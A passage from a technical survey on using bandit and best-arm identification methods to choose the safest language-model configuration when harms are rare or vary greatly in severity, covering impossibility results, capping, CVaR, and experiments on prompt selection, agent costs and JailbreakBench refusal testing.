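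With γ = 0.01, for example, an arm with α = 1 gives a reward of around 100 about once in 100 tests, and an arm with α = 2 gives a reward of around 10,000 about once in 10,000 tests. The larger reward is proportionally rarer, so the arms have similar averages and the tester can't tell from rarity alone which one is best. The model also requires a known upper limit on each arm's reward.

Track-and-Stop can handle this problem, but its repeated computations are especially slow here because general rewards require solving several nested optimisation problems. Bhattacharjee and colleagues simplify the computation with a *Poisson approximation*. Over n tests, the number of times an event with tiny probability p occurs follows almost exactly a Poisson distribution with mean np. The counts of different reward sizes are also nearly independent. The evidence from one test then becomes a sum of terms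 of the form p ln(p/q) + q − p, one for each reward size, and a few searches that repeatedly halve an interval find the ideal division.

The approximation affects only the choice of what to test next. The stopping rule still uses the exact divergence, so a poor approximation increases the number of tests, but the limit on the error probability still holds.

The 6- to 12-fold gain in speed mentioned earlier comes from four simulated problems with three or five arms, although in one of them the time fell from 97 seconds to under 7, a nearly 15-fold gain. Both methods used between about 0.9 million and 17 million tests. The approximation removes a computational obstacle but does not make rare events easier to observe.

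The analysis also shows why arms with rarer non-zero results get more of the budget. Only non-zero results carry much information, and an arm that produces one in 10,000 tests needs about 10,000 tests to show one. The ideal division gives most inferior arms just enough tests to expect a handful of non-zero results. If three of them produce one in about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tests, their shares are roughly in the ratio 1:10:100. The arm with the rarest non-zero results therefore determines the total number of tests needed. When some other arm's non-zero results are rarer than the best arm's, the best arm gets more tests than this rule implies, because the tester has to know its average precisely.

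Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that successive elimination does badly here. A mediocre arm with frequent rewards soon has a positive average, while a better arm with rare rewards still averages zero and is eliminated. This is true of the version they print, but its confidence intervals assume rewards between 0 and 1, and their rewards can be in the thousands. Intervals scaled to the possible rewards would protect the better arm, but the algorithm would then need very many samples to finish.

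### Rare failures

When the rare events are harms, an arm that has shown nothing so far is promising. In the advertising problem it might still be the best or the worst, because one enormous payout could transform its average. With yes-or-no harms there is no such payout, and a long run of zeros is exactly what a safe configuration produces. (Harms of very different sizes would bring the difficulty back.)

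*Selecting the Safest Design in Rare Event Settings* (Bhattacharjee and Juneja, 2024) works out the consequences for engineering simulations, such as models of power plants. Its example has three systems that fail with probabilities of 10⁻⁴, 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁰. After some multiple of 10,000 simulations each, the first system has failed often enough to rule it out. After some multiple of a million, the second can be ruled out too. That leaves the third as the safest, without anyone having to run the 10 billion simulations it would take to see it fail. The number of simulations needed therefore depends on the failure rate of the second-safest system. *Rare Events in Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandits* (Bhattacharjee, 2026), a talk abstract, gives the same conclusion.

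The formula above is consistent with this. The sum of the variances divided by the squared gap would be about 670 if the safest configuration had a harm rate of zero and the runner-up 0.15%, compared with 10,000 for rates of 0.1% and 0.15%. The favourable result therefore applies when one configuration is far safer than the rest. A developer comparing 16 similar system prompts has less reason to expect such a difference than an engineer comparing different designs.

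Their algorithm modifies Track-and-Stop in ways that would also help with language models:

1. It tests all systems equally in batches that grow tenfold until failures appear, so the tester does not need to know the failure rates beforehand.
2. It picks one of the systems with the lowest measured failure rate as a reference. If several are tied, the pick is arbitrary.
3. It drops another system only when the pairwise evidence against it passes the Track-and-Stop threshold.
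4. It stops testing any system with more than 20 failures until the final stage, because further failures would add little.
5. When every remaining system but one has failed, it divides further tests in the estimated ideal proportions.

Ties still occur, but they affect only which system serves as the reference. In halving, a tie can eliminate the safest candidate.

Bhattacharjee and Juneja also found that the ideal proportions from the lower bound can be misleading. Those proportions give clearly unsafe systems so few tests that the tester would expect less than one failure. Their algorithm deliberately tests such systems more than those proportions would require.

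In simulations of three small sets of systems, the algorithm always chose correctly. But there were only 1/δ runs, where δ is the permitted error probability, so by the rule of three they show only that the error probability is below about 3δ.

### What a developer can do

With 3,200 tests and the lower harm rates, an equal split produces about 8.5 harmful outputs across all 16 configurations combined. No schedule can rank the configurations reliably from so few, so a developer who cannot run more tests has to use other information or accept a less precise answer.

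Reducing the number of candidates has limited benefit. Even if the developer knew which two were the safest and gave each 1,600 tests, it would pick the less safe one about 35% of the time. If the other candidate had a harm rate of 0.3%, the developer would still pick it over the safest about 10% of the time. Discarding 14 candidates at random would keep the safest one only one time in eight. The developer therefore needs a good reason for each exclusion, such as earlier data or an obvious flaw in a prompt.

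A longer first round helps only if the budget can cover it. Even if the developer put all 3,200 tests into one round, nine or ten configurations would be tied at zero. For the twelve worst to average three harmful outputs each, the round would need 1,000 tests per configuration, or 16,000 in total. The developer needs a rough idea of the harm rates to choose that length in advance, which is why Bhattacharjee and Juneja use growing batches.

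Keeping every tied candidate is the simplest improvement to halving. If each of the four rounds drops only configurations that have failed, the safest one survives the first round 95% of the time instead of about 55%. At the end, about eight configurations remain, each with around 250 harmless tests, and the safest is among them nearly 80% of the time. A single false alarm from the judge eliminates a configuration, but so few outputs are flagged that a person can check every one.

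The developer can also screen candidates on a milder, more common failure. For example, the judge could count any reply that starts to help someone make a toxin, rather than only complete instructions. Kaur notes that a stricter scoring rule raises the measured rate and can make an infeasible test feasible. If the milder failure were a hundred times as common, the original example would apply and 3,200 tests would be enough.

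Mild failures can then stand in for severe ones only if both rank the configurations in the same order. Kaur compares this with drug trials, where a substitute measure such as a blood test is useful only if it predicts the outcome that matters in the patients concerned. Suppose two configurations have mild failure rates of 10% and 15%. If 1% of mild failures turn into severe ones for both, their severe failure rates are 0.1% and 0.15%, and the order is the same. But if the figure is 1.6% for the safer-looking configuration, its severe failure rate is 0.16% and the ranking is wrong. Checking these conversion rates directly would require observing enough severe failures, which is difficult because they are so rare.

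The risk is probably greatest when the candidates use different filters. A filter built to catch severe content could remove most of the severe failures and leave the mild ones untouched. Rankings may also change as more samples reveal rarer failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that one model gave harmful replies to fewer queries than another until the number of samples per query reached 1,000. A cautious developer could use the rate of mild failures only to drop candidates that do far worse than the others. For instance, a configuration with a 30% rate of mild failures would have fewer severe failures than one with a 10% rate only if its mild failures turned severe less than a third as often.

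Stronger attacks also make failures more common. In an illustrative calculation by Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against an unsafe system 90% of the time and against an acceptable one 10% of the time. If ordinary test prompts draw harm from the unsafe system once in 1,000 tries and from the acceptable one once in 2,000, one failed campaign is as informative as about 4,400 harmless replies to those prompts. An attack that succeeds 90% of the time against both systems does not help distinguish them. Kaur also insists that a campaign of a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, counts as one test. Importance sampling and extrapolation, which estimate rare harms from other data, are covered later with the measurements of real models.

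If the candidates remain tied, the developer can declare them indistinguishable and choose the most useful one. When none has produced a harmful reply in 250 tests each, the developer can state with 95% confidence, after correcting for 16 candidates, that each has a harm rate below about 2.3%. That limit may be low enough if the harm is only rudeness. But the developer could still choose a configuration with a 0.3% harm rate over one with a 0.1% rate, which would mean 200 extra harmful replies per 100,000 hostile requests.

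Breaking ties by usefulness may also select the survivor with the highest rate of rare harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth found that system prompts mostly change how willing a model is to refuse, so the most useful survivor may be the one that refuses least. A developer who breaks ties this way should first exclude any survivor that does clearly worse on the milder failure.

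## Theory: harms of very unequal severity

So far, every harmful output has counted as one harm. Suppose instead that the judge scores each output by the size of its harm, with 0 for harmless, and the developer wants the configuration with the lowest average harm. Configuration A causes a harm of size 1 in 1% of tests. Configuration B causes a harm of size 1 in 0.1% of tests, but once in 100,000 tests it also causes a harm of size 10,000. For example, A might sometimes insult users, while B insults them less often but very occasionally gives someone a working recipe for a toxin.

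A's average harm is 0.01 per test. B's is about ten times higher, with 0.001 from the small harms and 0.1 from the large one. But 10,000 tests of B miss the large harm about 90% of the time, which makes B look ten times safer than A. If the large harm appears once, B's measured average jumps to about 1, ten times too high, so no run of 10,000 tests can give a roughly correct figure for B's average harm.

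With yes-or-no harms, a long run without failures puts a useful upper limit on the harm rate. Here, 10,000 tests without a large harm show only that its rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At that rate, harms of size 10,000 would add 3 to the average, 300 times A's total. If larger harms are possible, the average could be higher.

### Why no number of tests is enough

Glynn and Juneja (2015), in *Ordinal optimization*, proved that when losses have no upper limit, any method that keeps its error probability below a set level δ on every such problem needs infinitely many tests on average. They state the result for finding the highest average. When the aim is to find the lowest average harm, the safest configuration is the one that needs infinitely many tests.

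Suppose a configuration A′ behaves like A, except that once in a million tests it causes a harm of size one million. Its average harm is 1.01, so it is much worse than B, and a reliable method must tell A from A′. One test of A gives about one millionth of a unit of evidence against A′, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With a 5% error limit, the method needs 2.65 units on average, or about 2.65 million tests. If the large harm is a thousand times rarer and a thousand times larger, the average is still 1.01, but the method needs about 2.65 billion tests. Because harms have no maximum size, the number of tests needed has no upper limit.

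The general proof works for any distribution of losses that has no upper limit. It takes a small share γ of the probability below some large value b and moves it above b. The evidence per test is then at most −ln(1 − γ), however large b is, while the new average is at least roughly γb, which grows without limit as b increases.

The problem behind the infinite average affects almost every run, not just a few extremely long ones. If γ is now the chance of the large harm in one test, the results of A and A′ differ in n tests with probability at most nγ. A method that wrongly chooses A′ at most 5% of the time can therefore correctly choose A within n tests at most 5% + nγ of the time. Because γ can be as small as desired, the method correctly chooses A in at most 5% of runs, however long the developer waits.

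The theorem holds even for *light-tailed* losses, where the chance of a loss above x falls at least exponentially as x grows. A′ is light-tailed because it never causes a harm above one million. The difficulty arises because the developer doesn't know how large the losses can get. Knowing that the best configuration leads by some minimum gap does not help, because A′ can be worse than B by any amount.

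The developer also cannot reliably estimate the required number of tests from the data. Glynn and Juneja examined a two-stage plan that uses early results to estimate how quickly the error probability falls, then sets the number of further tests accordingly. They showed that the error probability can exceed δ because an overly optimistic estimate makes the second stage too short.

Checking the winner with fresh tests has the same problem. *Optimal δ-Correct Best-Arm Selection for General Distributions* (Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn, 2019) relates the theorem to Bahadur and Savage's 1956 result that there is no effective test of whether a distribution's mean is zero if all that is known is that the mean exists. Under that condition, a developer can still certify a limit on a configuration's harm rate, but not on its average harm.

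### Slower progress with a fixed budget

A fixed-budget method does not have to guarantee an error probability, so it can still be right most of the time. With bounded scores, its error probability falls exponentially as the budget grows, so doubling a large budget roughly squares that probability, for example from 1% to 0.01%. Broadie, Han and Zeevi found in *Implications of heavy tails on simulation-based ordinal optimization* (2007) that the error probability falls only as a power of the budget when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are more common.

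Suppose the chance of a harm larger than x is about x^(−a), with a above 1. The likeliest way for the average of n tests to come out too high by Δ is for a single test to produce a harm of size nΔ. Any of the n tests could do this, so the probability is about

n × (nΔ)^(−a) = Δ^(−a) × n^(−(a − 1))

With a = 2, doubling the number of tests only halves this error probability, so reducing it from 1% to 0.01% takes 100 times as many tests instead of twice as many.

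This formula covers the case where a safe configuration looks dangerous because of one freak result. Conversely, a dangerous configuration can look safe because its large harm has not yet appeared, as in the opening example. The chance of this falls exponentially with more tests, but very slowly at first. B's large harm has still not appeared in 37% of runs after 100,000 tests and in 5% after 300,000.

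Careful allocation also helps less than it does with bounded scores. Giving a finalist twice as many tests halves its risk of an unlucky elimination when a = 2, but would roughly square that risk with bounded scores. Broadie and colleagues found that simple allocations can achieve the slower rate even when little is known about the distributions. In *Large Deviations Perspective on Ordinal Optimization of Heavy-tailed Systems*, Blanchet, Liu and Zwart (2008) derived more precise error estimates, which suggest the best fixed division of tests when the candidates have similar tails.

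### Putting a cap on severity

The simplest remedy is to choose a maximum size and count anything worse as that size. The theorem then no longer applies, and the methods for bounded scores work again. In the example, however, the cap decides which configuration wins:

| Largest size counted | A's average | B's average | Safer | Tests of each until the gap is two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
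| 1 | 0.01 | 0.00101 | B | about 540 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.002 | B | about 6,900 |
| 900 | 0.01 | 0.01 | tie | no number is enough |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.101 | A | about 480,000 |

A low cap reduces the number of tests needed to compare configurations because it removes most of the large harm from the scores. It also makes the choice look more certain than it is, since the error bars describe only the capped scores. Methods with a proven error limit need far more tests than the table shows. At a cap of 10,000, Hoeffding intervals would need about 100 billion tests of each configuration to distinguish A from B, and empirical Bernstein intervals would need nearly 6 million.

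### Assuming a limit on the average square

The developer could instead assume a limit u on the average squared harm, which is one kind of *moment bound*. This allows harms of any size if they are rare enough, and it means that harms larger than x can add at most u/x to the average harm. B's average squared harm is about 1,000. Agrawal, Juneja and Glynn proved that a known bound of this kind makes the problem solvable. Their algorithm, which resembles Track-and-Stop, needs the fewest tests possible as the allowed error probability approaches zero.

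A simpler method by Glynn and Juneja uses the bound to choose a cap that removes at most half of the smallest gap that matters. For A and B, the cap would be about 5,500, and the guarantee would require about 87 billion tests of each. Most of those tests are needed because the guarantee relies on Hoeffding's inequality.

Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, describe two estimates of an average that use the moment bound more efficiently. The *truncated mean* replaces every score above a threshold with zero before averaging. The threshold is √(ut/ln(1/δ)) for test number t, so it rises as the tests accumulate and less is left out. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate exceeds the true average by at most

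4√(u ln(1/δ) / n)

Separating A from B with a 5% limit on errors in either direction would take about 29 million tests of each configuration.

The *median-of-means* estimate divides the tests into k equal groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. It is too high by more than a given margin only if at least half of the group averages are. If the margin is wide enough that each group average has at most a 1 in 4 chance of being too high by more than that, the chance that at least half of them are is at most e^(−k/8). About 24 groups are therefore enough for a 5% error probability. Separating A from B this way would take about 350 million tests of each, because the proven margin is wider than for the truncated mean.

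Both estimates reduce the influence of extreme results, which may be the most important ones in safety testing. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 tests of B in 24 groups and the large harm occurs once. It changes the average of only one group, so it has little effect on the median. The developer would still rank B as safer than A, despite having seen B produce a working toxin recipe. This does not contradict the guarantee, because its margin with 10,000 tests is almost 8, far more than the average harm of either configuration.

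The developer also needs to know the bound u. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja (2020) note in *Optimal Best-Arm Identification Methods for Tail-Risk Measures* that engineers can sometimes derive such a bound mathematically for a simulation, and that long price histories show how heavy the tails of financial returns are. A developer testing a new system prompt has neither a derivation nor a long history. Inferring a bound from the tests is also hard, because two distributions with very different moments can produce almost identical data. Even estimating the moment and multiplying it by a generous factor can give a bound that is far too low. In most runs of 10,000 tests, B's measured average square would be about 0.001, and multiplying that by a thousand gives 1, which is a thousandth of the true value.

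Even small errors in the assumed bounds can make an algorithm perform much worse. In *Statistically Robust, Risk-Averse Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kagrecha, Nair and Jagannathan (2020) simulated ten candidates and gave one algorithm correct bounds and a second slightly wrong ones. The wrong bounds halved the cap on losses, from about 13 to 6.7, and the second algorithm did very poorly. A third algorithm with the same wrong bounds did nearly as well as the first, because its cap also grew with the budget.

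### Ranking by a quantile

Another option is to compare quantiles instead of averages. The 99.5% *quantile*, which the finance industry calls value at risk, is the smallest level of harm that at least 99.5% of tests do not exceed. Moving a tiny probability to a much more severe harm changes the average greatly but barely affects most quantiles. This allowed Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja to build a quantile-based method that works without any assumptions about the distributions.

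The weakness of a quantile is that it does not depend on how bad the harms beyond it are. A's 99.5% quantile is 1 and B's is 0, so B would rank as safer even if its rare harm had size ten million. To include that harm, the developer would have to use a quantile above the 99.999% level, which takes hundreds of thousands of tests to estimate.

Quantiles can also be unstable when losses fall into separate clusters. Glynn and Juneja give an example in which a very small shift of probability moves a quantile from one cluster to another. A has this problem at the 99% level. Its quantile is 0 at its harm rate of 1% but would be 1 at any higher rate, so no realistic number of tests could determine whether the quantile is 0 or 1.

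A similar approach is to count only harms above a chosen size and pick the configuration that causes the fewest. The developer is then comparing rare yes-or-no harms again. Ahn and Kim (2023) study this criterion in *Risk-Sensitive Ordinal Optimization* and describe ordinary random sampling as highly inefficient for it.

### CVaR: the average of the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in the worst 5%, or another chosen fraction, of cases, so it takes account of how bad those cases are. Suppose 95 of 100 tests are harmless and the other five cause harms of size 1, 1, 2, 4 and 12. The average harm across all the tests is 0.2, and the CVaR for the worst 5% is (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 12)/5 = 4. If the largest harm were 112 instead of 12, the CVaR would be 24, while the 95% quantile would still be 0.

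The general formula for the worst fraction β is

CVaR = v + E[max(X − v, 0)] / β

where X is the loss and v is its 1 − β quantile. The formula also covers cases where many losses are equal to v.

Only the worst few results determine the estimate. In the running example, an equal split gives each configuration 200 tests, so the CVaR for the worst 5% depends on 10 of them and the CVaR for the worst 1% on two. In the error bound that Kagrecha and colleagues use for bounded losses, the number of tests appears only multiplied by β. Reducing β from 5% to 1% therefore takes five times as many tests for the same accuracy.

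When harms are rarer than the chosen fraction β, CVaR is the average harm divided by β. For the worst 1%, CVaR is 1 for A and 10.1 for B. This ranks them correctly, but the ratio is the same as for the averages, and the comparison needs just as many tests. CVaR gives different information from the average only when harms are common, as with the hostile prompts in the running example. There it can distinguish a configuration with many mild failures from one with fewer but much worse failures.

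CVaR is also subject to the impossibility result. Agrawal, Koolen and Juneja point out that moving a tiny probability to an extreme loss can raise the CVaR by any amount, so a method with a guaranteed error limit again needs infinitely many tests. When a bound on a moment of the loss distribution is known, their algorithm needs the fewest tests possible as the allowed error probability approaches zero. The CVaR guarantees in Prompt Risk Control likewise depend on losses having a limited range.

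### A method that needs no tail parameters

Kagrecha and colleagues also designed fixed-budget methods for developers who have no moment bound. One version follows the schedule of successive rejects but caps each score at n^q before estimating the CVaR, where n is the number of tests of that configuration so far and q is a setting below 1/2. The cap rises with n and eventually exceeds any fixed size. The error probability falls roughly like e^(−cT^(1 − 2q)), where c depends on the problem. They proved that no method that is eventually right on every problem, including heavy-tailed ones, can always achieve a fully exponential decrease.

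This is consistent with Glynn and Juneja's theorem because the method does not guarantee an error bound for any given number of tests. Its bound applies only above some minimum number, and that minimum depends on the unknown distributions.

For A and B, that number is about 7 billion tests of each configuration when q = 0.3, the value in most of the paper's experiments. A ranks as safer only once the cap exceeds 900. After 10,000 tests the cap is about 16, so B's large harm would count as 16 instead of 10,000. If the developer measured severity in thousands, the same harm would have size 10 and the cap would not affect it. Choosing a unit therefore means implicitly guessing how large the harms can be.

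Capped estimates did much better than plain averages in the experiments with ten heavy-tailed candidates, and about as well with light-tailed candidates. But capping made dangerous configurations look safer when the best candidate had a lighter tail than its rivals, which is the case safety testers have most reason to worry about. Median-based estimates understated the harm from those rivals even more.

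### Extreme results among many candidates

Automatically generating system prompts can produce thousands of candidates, some of which will almost certainly have extreme results by chance. Li, Fan and Hong (2025), in *UCB for Large-Scale Pure Exploration*, cite earlier findings that methods designed for normally distributed scores often work well on heavy-tailed scores when there are fewer than 20 candidates, but lose much of their accuracy at around 500.

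Li and colleagues studied methods that always test the candidate with the best optimistic score, which is its measured average plus a bonus that shrinks as that candidate gets more tests, and that finally choose the candidate with the most tests. They proved that a budget proportional to the number of candidates is enough to keep the chance of a right choice from falling to zero as that number grows. The variances must stay below a common limit, which the tester doesn't need to know, and the best candidate must lead by a fixed gap.

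In simulations with up to 32,768 candidates and 100 tests per candidate, one such method chose correctly more than half the time with lognormal scores, which have a heavy upper tail. The variances were about 1 and the gap was 0.1. For those values, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of a correct choice is below 10⁻⁷¹, so a developer has to rely on the simulations when setting a budget.

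Those simulations may also overstate how well the methods would work on harm scores. The extreme results in the lognormal case are unusually good, whereas severe harms are unusually bad results. The methods did worse with distributions that also produce very low scores. Li and colleagues suggest that a few bad early results can stop the best candidate from being tested again. One severe failure early on could do the same to a safe configuration.

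### Who sets the limit

The table of caps shows that the choice between A and B depends on whether one toxin recipe is worse than 900 insults. More tests can show how often each occurs, but not how bad it is. On this view, a severity limit is a value judgement, and a developer who leaves it to the default settings of a statistical method still makes that judgement without explaining it.

Practical severity scales are bounded. Judges give ratings from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 5, and even the worst disaster can harm only a finite number of people. The conditions for Glynn and Juneja's theorem therefore don't hold, but choosing the limit still requires judgement. On a five-point scale, the toxin recipe counts as at most five insults, and B looks almost ten times safer than A. A limit of 8 billion people would cover every possible harm, but detecting the same gap with Hoeffding intervals would then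 take more than 600 billion times as many tests as with a limit of 10,000.

A developer can avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the most severe harms out of the average and giving them a separate limit. Kagrecha and colleagues similarly recommend studying limits on risk, because it is often unclear how much weight to give CVaR relative to the average. In the example, the developer could require a rate of toxin recipes below 1 in 100,000 and choose among the configurations that pass. The limit is still a judgement, but people without statistical training can understand and dispute it. Certifying one configuration would take about 300,000 tests, none of them producing a toxin recipe, and would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices Zhou and colleagues reported for single graded replies. B, whose rate is exactly at the limit, would pass about 5% of the time.

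## Experiments: adaptive testing of prompts, models and guardrails

Most experiments on adaptive testing of language models count common events, such as wrong answers to school mathematics problems, and score each reply between 0 and 1, so they avoid the difficulties posed by rare and very severe harms. Few of the experiments involve safety. Their results show how much a developer can save when conditions suit the methods.

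### Thirty prompts and 150 tests

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of treating prompt selection as fixed-budget best-arm identification in *Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification*. Earlier work had concentrated on generating good prompts. To choose among them, researchers tested every candidate equally or used bandit algorithms designed to maximize total reward during testing. Shi and colleagues instead used sequential halving and Continuous Rejects.

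In the main experiment, a language model wrote 30 candidate instructions for each task, and each method had 150 tests to choose one. With GPT-3.5, the instructions chosen by halving gave on average 15% higher accuracy than those chosen by an equal split, and 5% higher than those chosen by UCB, a standard bandit algorithm. Continuous Rejects improved on the equal split by 12% and on UCB by 3%.

With a total of 150 tests for 30 candidates, halving runs five rounds of 30 tests, so it drops half of the candidates after testing each one once. That can work when the candidates differ greatly. In the running example, testing each of the 16 configurations once would produce about four harmful replies, so halving would have to choose about half of its eight eliminations arbitrarily.

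Continuous Rejects beat the equal split by 9.7% with 10 tests per candidate, but with 30 all methods did about equally well. These averages cover only 12 of 47 tasks, because Shi and colleagues excluded those on which every candidate scored near zero or near one. Testing a well-guarded model, whose configurations all have harm rates near zero, resembles the excluded tasks.

Gains can also be small when the developer wants a Pareto set of configurations instead of a single best one. In *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026), the best method improved on an equal split of the budget by only 2 to 4% when tested with 30 prompts on a summarization task, as measured by the area of score combinations that the chosen prompts match or beat.

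### Letting one configuration's tests inform another's

Halving evaluates each configuration using only its own tests. If many candidates are variations on one another, a result for one should also shift the estimates for similar ones.

Shi and colleagues did this with *embeddings*. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One of their methods groups the prompts into clusters, uses part of the budget to find the best cluster, and uses the rest to test prompts within it. Another trains a small model to predict a prompt's score from its embedding, then drops the prompts with the lowest predictions. Both can rank untested prompts. With 150 prompts and only 100 tests, they beat an existing embedding-based method by 21% and 28% with GPT-3.5.

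The safety risk is that similarly worded prompts can produce different behaviour. Adding "unless the user is a professional" to a system prompt would barely change its embedding, but attackers might easily exploit the exception by claiming to be professionals.

Zhou and colleagues used the test results themselves to predict missing scores. The results form a table with a row for each configuration, a column for each test prompt, and a score in each cell. In a *rank-one* table, every score is the product of one number for the row and one for the column. If configuration A gives harmful replies on 20% of attempts at prompt 1 and 40% at prompt 2, and B does so on 10% of attempts at prompt 1, a rank-one model predicts 20% for B on prompt 2 without any test. An exact rank-one table with 48 rows and 50 columns can be completed from as few as 97 of its 2,400 cells. Real tables are only approximately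 rank-one, so a method needs more known cells.

Their simpler algorithm, UCB-E, always tests the configuration with the highest value of

measured score + √(a/n)

where n is the number of tests of that configuration so far and a is a setting, which they fixed at 1. The low-rank version, UCB-E-LRF, works as follows:

1. It tests a random 5% of the cells.
2. It fits 64 rank-one models, each to a different random part of the results.
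3. It fills each empty cell with the average prediction and takes the disagreement among the models as the uncertainty.
4. It picks the configuration with the highest optimistic score, tests it on the prompts where the models disagree most, and refits.

Zhou and colleagues tested both algorithms on six stored tables, repeating every run 50 times. Each table had 103 to 205 models or prompts and 784 to 1,546 questions. On a table of 153 models, both algorithms found the best model after filling 8% of the cells, while methods that chose cells at random needed to fill 80 to 90%.

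The low-rank version did slightly worse on easy tables but saved about another 10% of the cells on the hardest ones. The two hardest tables compared different prompts for a single model, which are hard to rank because they tend to score alike. A developer comparing system prompts for one fixed model is therefore likely to see savings closer to those on the hard tables. The theoretical guarantee for UCB-E does not help set the budget. For the table of 153 models, it gives no meaningful bound even with enough tests to fill every cell.

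A rank-one model assumes that the same prompts are difficult for every configuration. If one filter has an unusual gap, such as failing to catch harmful requests written in Welsh, the model will predict low harm rates for that filter on untested Welsh prompts because the other filters achieved low rates on them. Models of higher rank could represent the gap, but Zhou and colleagues found that these models did worse because they need more data.

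The same replies can also be used in several comparisons. *Inference-Aware Prompt Optimization for Aligning Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mahmud, Nakamura and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that generate N replies and deliver the best one or the majority answer. The replies from a test with N = 32 can be split into four tests with N = 8. Its version of halving reuses replies in this way to search over prompts and values of N together. On a task that scores helpfulness and harmlessness, the method compared 640 combinations and reused the same replies for 27 sets of user preferences. It beat the equal split and three standard bandit methods on that task and five others.

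Their shortcut of first screening the prompts with single replies sometimes eliminated the prompt that would have performed best in the full test. Suppose one prompt leads to the right answer 40% of the time on one question and 90% on another, while a second prompt does so 62% of the time on both. The first prompt is better on single replies, averaging 65% to the second's 62%, but the second is better under a majority vote over 10 replies, by 77% to 63%. A developer whose product generates several replies therefore has to test it with several replies.

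### Prior beliefs and unequal costs

Testing a large model can cost many times as much as testing a small one, but UCB-E treats all tests as equally expensive. Xie, He and Cao (2026) account for these cost differences in *Efficient Cost-Aware LLM Evaluation via Bayesian Bandit Gittins Indices*. They start with a *prior*, a probability distribution for each configuration's true score before any tests, and update it after every batch of results.

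The *Gittins index* of a configuration answers a hypothetical question. Suppose the developer could stop testing it and take an alternative with a known score α. If α is high, stopping is better, and if it is low, another batch of tests is worth the cost. The index is the value of α at which the two are equally good. It can be written as

index = s − r

where s is the current estimate of the score and r depends only on the cost, the prior, the noise and the number of batches so far. Greater uncertainty and cheaper tests both raise the index. The developer can compute every r in advance, so choosing the next configuration requires only a table lookup.

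The method always tests the configuration with the highest index, and stops when that configuration has already run on every example. Xie and colleagues proved that this gives the best possible balance between the final choice's score and the testing cost, if scores are normally distributed and the developer must fully test a configuration before choosing it. The full-testing requirement suits a developer who also needs an accurate measurement of the chosen configuration.

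They tested the method on two of Zhou and colleagues' tables and on 57 school and university subjects, each with 1,500 combinations of model and prompt template. With 10% of the budget needed for full testing, it usually reached lower simple regret than UCB-E and the low-rank version. On the larger tables, its stopping rule sometimes ended testing after about 1% of the cells.

Part of this success comes from better information. The version that did best on hard subjects used a prior fitted to the kind of data being tested, and UCB-E cannot use a prior. A general prior was competitive on several easier or smaller problems, but it puts about 95% of its probability on scores between 10% and 90%. The method also assumes the largest variance that a yes-or-no score can have, which is about 25 times too large for a harm rate of 1%. A developer would need to change both the general prior and the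 assumed variance before using the method on well-guarded configurations.

### Choosing software agents with a dollar budget

Agents make the cost problem worse because nobody knows what a run will cost until it ends. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, reconstructed the costs and results of 34 agent runs on 48 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench, and of runs on six other benchmarks. They then simulated a team with a limited budget for testing agents and a cap on the chosen agent's running cost.

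A choice counted as successful if the agent was affordable and statistically indistinguishable from the best affordable one on the full data. Halving reached an 80% success score on SWE-bench after spending $354, which is 6.6% of the $5,400 cost of testing everything. Most of that saving was possible without halving, since an equal split, which runs every agent on the same randomly chosen tasks, needed $756 to reach the same score.

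| Benchmark | Halving | Random tasks for every agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | $354 | $756 |
| CORE-Bench | $744 | $1,292 |
| USACO | $73 | $73 |
| GAIA | $1,172 | not reached with 40% of the full cost |

Halving was cheapest on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the other, and more elaborate methods rarely improved on it. These results are for the case where the team knows the cost of each run beforehand. Without that knowledge, halving was cheapest on only four of the seven. With a 10% budget on SWE-bench, it exceeded the budget every time, though only by about $3 on average.

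The definition of success is also loose. On the SciCode benchmark, the data showed no clear difference between any two agents, so every affordable choice counted as a success. On SWE-bench, with a quarter of the full budget, halving picked the best affordable agent only 60.5% of the time, though its average shortfall was small, at 1.4 percentage points.

Srinivasan and Menzies also calculated the smallest difference between two agents that can be detected when both attempt the same tasks. Only tasks on which the agents get different results help to distinguish them. If there are m such tasks and all favour the same agent, the standard exact test gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)ᵐ. This is 6.25% for five tasks and 3.1% for six, so significance at the 5% level requires at least six. In a set of 48 tasks, that is a difference of 12.5 percentage points. An agent run that cost $171 scored 14.6 points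 higher than one that cost $34, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for the many comparisons.

Choosing tasks because they separate the candidates well can distort other measurements. When the simulated team ran only tasks of medium difficulty, it underestimated the agents' full running costs by about 20%, because the hardest tasks cost 1.7 times as much per attempt. A developer who concentrates on the hostile prompts that best separate the candidates would similarly get a biased estimate of the harm rate.

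### Refusals on JailbreakBench

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, tested one system at a time and chose which prompt to repeat next. In bandit terms, the arms are the test prompts rather than the configurations. The safety experiment used GPT-4o mini and 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public collection, to count the requests that the model refuses with a probability above some threshold, such as 95%.

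The method keeps a probability distribution for each request's refusal rate and repeats the request whose next result should most reduce uncertainty about the count. At a threshold of 95%, this was no better than taking the requests in turn. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54 to 84% of the tests.

The reason is that confirming a higher refusal rate takes more repetitions, much as in the rule of three. Starting from a uniform prior, 13 refusals in a row are enough for 95% confidence that the refusal rate is above 80%, but the same confidence that it is above 95% takes 58. The model almost always refused most of the requests, so nearly all of them needed many repetitions at the 95% threshold, and there was little to gain from choosing among them. This failure is more informative for a safety tester than the savings, because serious harms call for high thresholds.

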